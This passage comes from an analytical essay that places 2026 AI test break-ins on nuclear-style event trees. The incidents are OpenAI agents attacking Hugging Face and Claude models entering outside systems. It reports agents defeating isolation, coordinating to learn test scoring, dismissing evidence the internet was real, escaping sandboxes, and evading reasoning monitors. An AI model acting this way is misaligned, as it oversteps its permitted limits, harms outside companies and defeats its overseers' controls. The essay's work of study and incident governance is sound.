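| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | An attempt found only by its effects, with nothing suspicious in the written reasoning |

An attempt that a monitor caught by reading the model's reasoning would contradict the third claim and support the fourth. Checking an event against the claims in this way requires no probabilities, and it makes it harder for a company to treat a caught attempt simply as proof that its safeguards work. But the claims cannot be used to score events. Without an estimate of how often monitors miss an attempt, nobody can calculate how close an event came to serious harm, or whether ten minor events should worry the company more than one severe one.

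### From incident analysis to corrected models

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent. Most existing work either reconstructs the causes of one incident or looks for patterns across many. In 2024, Mylius demonstrated a version of causal reconstruction that used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. This could produce many trees with little effort, but a language model working from a news story can only suggest plausible causes, and someone with the logs would still have to find out which of them was real.

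Correcting a quantitative risk model after an incident is not yet an established practice for AI, though someone may have done it. Cyber risk models would be the easiest to start with, because security investigators already use the names of their steps. Investigators could record how far each intrusion got and which AI system the attackers used, and modelers could then replace an expert's estimate with a count. The modelers would also have to keep the old version, so that people could later check whether the incident had fitted the model before it was changed.

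## Placing the 2026 AI break-ins on risk models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during similar tests. Nobody had a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of AI testing to place these events on. But the companies have published enough detail for an analyst to draw an event tree and compare it with what the companies wrote about severe risks before the incidents.

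### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on an internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and did not intend to release it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

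In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes failures of several barriers:

- The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Both kinds of isolation failed at the same place, a shared server that supplied the agents with software packages.
- Monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.
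- The server stopped working on 4 July, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- Hugging Face's own defenses failed from 11 July.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents a week later, while investigating an alert about activity on its systems.

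Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. The terms of the investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of which barriers failed comes mostly from OpenAI.

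Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. In a PRA, giving an impossible task to a persistent agent would be a natural initiating event, and here it probably occurred in about one task in five.

### Four incidents with Claude

The same outside partner built all four of the tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic describes seven runs:

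| Model | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | No |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Yes, after concluding that they were real |
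| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | It had tried to abandon the task but could not |

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. An analyst who placed the incidents on a risk model in July would therefore have recorded one failed barrier and missed a second.

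### One event tree for both companies

The tree below begins when a cyber test starts, and each path continues only as far as it needs to.

| Path | End | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation holds | Nothing leaves the test | Presumably in most tests |
| Isolation fails, model stops | Outside contact without an attack | Probably, but such runs are easy to overlook |
| Isolation fails, model continues, monitoring leads staff to intervene | Attack interrupted | Briefly, at OpenAI in early July |
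| The same, but nobody intervenes and the target resists | Failed attack | Yes, in some attempts by OpenAI's agents |
| The same, but the target fails and the harm stays limited | Break-in | Yes, in all five incidents |
| The same, but the harm spreads | Severe accident | No |

The five incidents end on the same path, but the tree leaves out important differences between them. Isolation failed at OpenAI because agents defeated it, while in the Claude tests it was never in place. The tree also has only one branch point for whether the model stops. Anthropic's research model continued at that point, broke in and then stopped, so an analyst would have to add a second one after the break-in.

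The monitoring branch is also too coarse. On 27 June the monitor raised an alert, and people decided not to act on it. An analyst who recorded the alert as a success would repeat the mistake NRC staff made about emergency cooling in the 1977 Davis-Besse event.

"Harm stays limited" needs care too. When harm stops growing because a run ends, that is not evidence of a working barrier. Hugging Face ended the first break-in by cutting off access, but in the Claude incidents, Anthropic learned of the harm only when it searched old records. The January break-in by Opus 4.6 came to light in August.

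The tree was drawn with hindsight from five incidents, yet a sixth from the same summer doesn't fit it. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no isolation to fail.

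### Did earlier documents include the sequence?

The developers had anticipated parts of this sequence:

| Part of the sequence | Where it appeared beforehand | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| A model evades its developer's controls | OpenAI's definition of loss of control | Yes |
| A model finds unknown flaws and runs an attack by itself | OpenAI's highest tier of cyber risk | Yes, as an ability |
| A model acts recklessly or explains away evidence | Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models | In milder forms |
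| A model has a task with no permitted solution and an internet connection it was told did not exist | Not in Anthropic's tests before release | No |
| Agents meant to work separately find one another and cooperate | Not in OpenAI's tiers for loss of control | No |

The OpenAI entries come from the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published about two months before the break-in. The framework mostly covers released models, and covers internal ones only in some cases. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The model behind most of the attack was an unreleased prototype running with its safeguards off.

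The 1994 drain-down at Wolf Creek exposed the same kind of gap, a missing operating state. In both cases the documents focused on normal operation and gave much less attention to a state in which people had deliberately disabled protection.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, regardless of release plans. But developers use tests such as ExploitGym to find out how capable a model is, so the rule cannot require safeguards during the test that first shows a model has reached that level.

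Weak security is a fair explanation of the first branch. OpenAI had built controls against unauthorized internet traffic, so its engineers had considered that risk, and Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. But weak security doesn't explain why people who saw the agents' activity in June let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that such behavior does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. One of the outside investigators published an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

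OpenAI also had a close precursor. During internal use, a long-running model had got around a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to post a result on a public website. The harm was trivial, but isolation had failed and the model had continued, as in the first two branches of the tree. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access some weeks before 20 July. Yet OpenAI still monitored models' written reasoning more in internal coding than in research tests. The lesson seems not to have spread within the company, much as the lesson of the 1977 event at Davis-Besse did not spread between organizations.

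On balance, the documents listed part of the sequence, naming its beginning and the feared end but not the steps between them. "Loss of control" is too broad to count as a match, as was the branch labeled "cooling fails" in the first section.

### Which steps can have a probability

Companies can measure the chance that isolation fails, by checking network records and by attacking their own test environments. Anthropic's figures do not yet give that number. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, which comprised six runs:

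6 / 141,006 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

The rate is about one break-in per 23,500 runs. It combines the chance that the connection was open with the chances of everything that followed, so it cannot be used as the probability of any single branch.

Researchers can estimate the chance that a model continues by repeating the scenario. In a simulated version of a wrongly configured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to about 30 percent of the time. These estimates apply to one scenario, and Anthropic is unsure how well they carry over to real systems.

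Developers can roughly estimate how well monitoring works by replaying records of past incidents. Anthropic's filter for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in depth. With only three cases, the 95 percent interval for the filter's success rate runs from about 10 to 99 percent. Developers could narrow that interval by replaying more cases, but a monitor they have improved since an incident will do better on that incident than on the next one.

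The monitoring and model branches are also linked. A different Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The faulty reasoning that accompanied the attack also caused a barrier against it to fail. Multiplying separate probabilities for the two branches would therefore understate the risk, as it did when steam reached several safety systems at once.

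The last two steps have no usable probability. Whether a target resists depends on which of the world's computer systems a model happens to attack, and nobody can list them with the chance of each. For the spread of harm, the only data are five break-ins without a severe accident. The method used earlier for the 74 precursors gives an upper 95 percent limit on p, the chance that a break-in becomes severe:

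(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.45

The true chance could be anywhere from negligible to almost one in two. The upper limit is weaker than this range suggests, because one partner built four of the five tests.

In the Hugging Face case, isolation, the model, monitoring and the target all failed, so under the NRC's convention the score would equal the chance that the harm spreads. More serious events are therefore harder to score, because the steps that developers can measure drop out of the calculation and only steps they can't measure remain.

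### New controls, but hardly a new risk model

OpenAI first changed its controls. It stopped using the research model that had led the attack, and in August it paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation, continuous security testing, and the extension of monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored activity. OpenAI also promised to extend its *Preparedness Framework*.

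A month later, on 20 September, another model escaped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering, and that the mechanism for shutting it down failed. OpenAI then rebuilt its training environments to work offline. Its October report, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, says that when OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

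In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that training now runs without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model online, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Treating research as its own stage partly closes the gap in operating states.

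Anthropic also tightened its monitoring, test environments and requirements for partners. Its most relevant change was to add a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. The tests now include the situation they had missed, though Anthropic says other gaps probably remain. OpenAI's closest equivalent is a planned list of events that trigger escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents.

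These corrections are sensible, but most are controls, tests and procedures. None is a revised risk model like those in the nuclear industry, where analysts add the missing path and recalculate the total risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, describes structured safety arguments as a goal and acknowledges that matching the rigor of nuclear power or aviation will be hard.

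### Objections to the comparison with reactors

AI models change much faster than reactors. An estimate based on Mythos 5 would have been almost three times too high for its successors, and developers replace models within months. This is a strong objection to scoring, since analysts would be pooling data from models that no longer exist. The rate of change matters much less for a list of sequences, because the same sequence persisted across models. Four Claude models and at least two OpenAI models entered outside systems during tests.

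Unlike reactor parts, AI agents can also look for a way around a barrier. OpenAI's agents were back online within about two days of the server's repair, and they were more likely to use the message board when they had longer to work. A fixed failure probability for isolation makes little sense if the chance of escape grows with the agents' skill and the time they have. But a list of events can still include "a model finds another route after a repair", which happened in both July and September.

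Copies of a model share its flaws, so they do not fail independently. If analysts counted every agent or run that took part, the Hugging Face incident would account for about 700 of the 707 cases, even though it is only one of five incidents. The NRC's count by reactor has a smaller version of this problem. Analysts can avoid this by counting incidents and recording the number of copies separately. A shared flaw even helps in a test of fit, because one incident can reveal a gap that affects every copy.

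There is also no agreed counterpart to core damage or to the reactor-year. OpenAI's framework sets nearly the same threshold for severe harm as California's law, but no physical state like a damaged core marks the approach to it. The choice of denominator is just as open. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records of many kinds and found the same seven runs:

7 / 481,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸

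This rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the one from the first search, although the break-ins are almost the same. Until developers agree on what to count, nobody can add up scores or compare companies. Whether an event was on a list doesn't depend on either choice.

Models may behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In the simulated replication, the two newer Claude models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, so they might do better on real systems. Making the real internet more recognizable hardly changed Mythos 5's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. The estimates could therefore be wrong in either direction. Real incidents avoid part of this problem because their consequences are real even if the model wrote that its environment was simulated. But a model that behaves well only when it appears to be watched could also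 cause incidents that nobody notices. That would weaken both a test of fit and a score.

The most damaging objection is that developers control disclosure, because this affects both methods. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin quote Kai Chen, an alignment research lead at the company, as saying that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. METR could publish its findings on Hugging Face, but OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced their editing. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one critic called for access like that of the US board that investigates transport accidents.

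Selective disclosure makes any rate of AI incidents unreliable. It matters less for testing whether incidents fit a risk model, because one disclosed incident outside the model's list of scenarios is enough to show a gap.

### A minimal loop for AI

A workable program could operate without estimating any probabilities, including the chance of a catastrophe. It would need a rule for reporting events, a list of accident sequences fixed in advance, a public count of events that match none of them, and a deadline for correcting the list.

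The reporting rule should name observable events, whether or not they cause harm. A developer would report whenever a model reached a system outside its permitted boundary, used a credential that nobody had given it, communicated with agents it was supposed to be isolated from, or disabled a monitor. The developer would also report any decision to continue after a serious alert. The rule has to cover training, testing and internal use, where these events happened.

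An OpenAI team noticed the message board and unauthorized internet access around 26 May. OpenAI's new voluntary procedure allows six business days to report incidents that are ready for disclosure, and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Under the six-day limit, a report would have been due on 3 June, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented the attack, since staff saw a clear alert in late June and let the test continue, but people outside that team could have questioned the decision to continue.

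Developers would then publish a dated list of sequences and leave it unchanged until the next scheduled revision. Each entry should give the operating state, the initiating event, the barriers that fail, any link between those failures, and the outcome. An entry might read, "During a test with safeguards off, a model with an impossible task gets online through a shared service, staff see an alert but continue the test, and the model enters an outside company's systems." "Loss of control" alone would not count as a match. Outside evaluators should agree on the level of detail beforehand, or a developer could make every event fit by writing vague entries.

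Someone other than the developer should compare each event with the list and record whether it fits, fits in part, lies outside, or can't be classified because the evidence is insufficient. The last category is needed because companies can redact the evidence, and unresolved events should still be counted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. A first result could therefore be provisional, and the evaluators would keep it on record even if the explanation changed, as Anthropic's did between July and September.

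Judged against the documents that existed before July, each of the five break-ins would count as a partial fit at best. Together they would amount to about two gaps rather than five, because the four Claude incidents share an internet connection that should not have been there. The public count should give the number of events, the number of gaps and the number of agents involved. NASA's practice of asking where else the same mechanism could operate would be useful here, since another company may have the same kind of shared server or the same testing partner.

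The deadline for adding a missing sequence has to suit the pace of AI development. The NRC took nine years after Wolf Creek to produce its first interim models of shut-down reactors, and an AI developer would replace its AI models many times in that period. Ninety days would be a reasonable starting point. Within that time, the developer would have to add the sequence or publish its reasons for leaving it out, and keep the old list of sequences available for comparison. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests the day after it rebuilt its server in July. Tests of the same kind should wait until the list has at least a provisional entry for the missing sequence.
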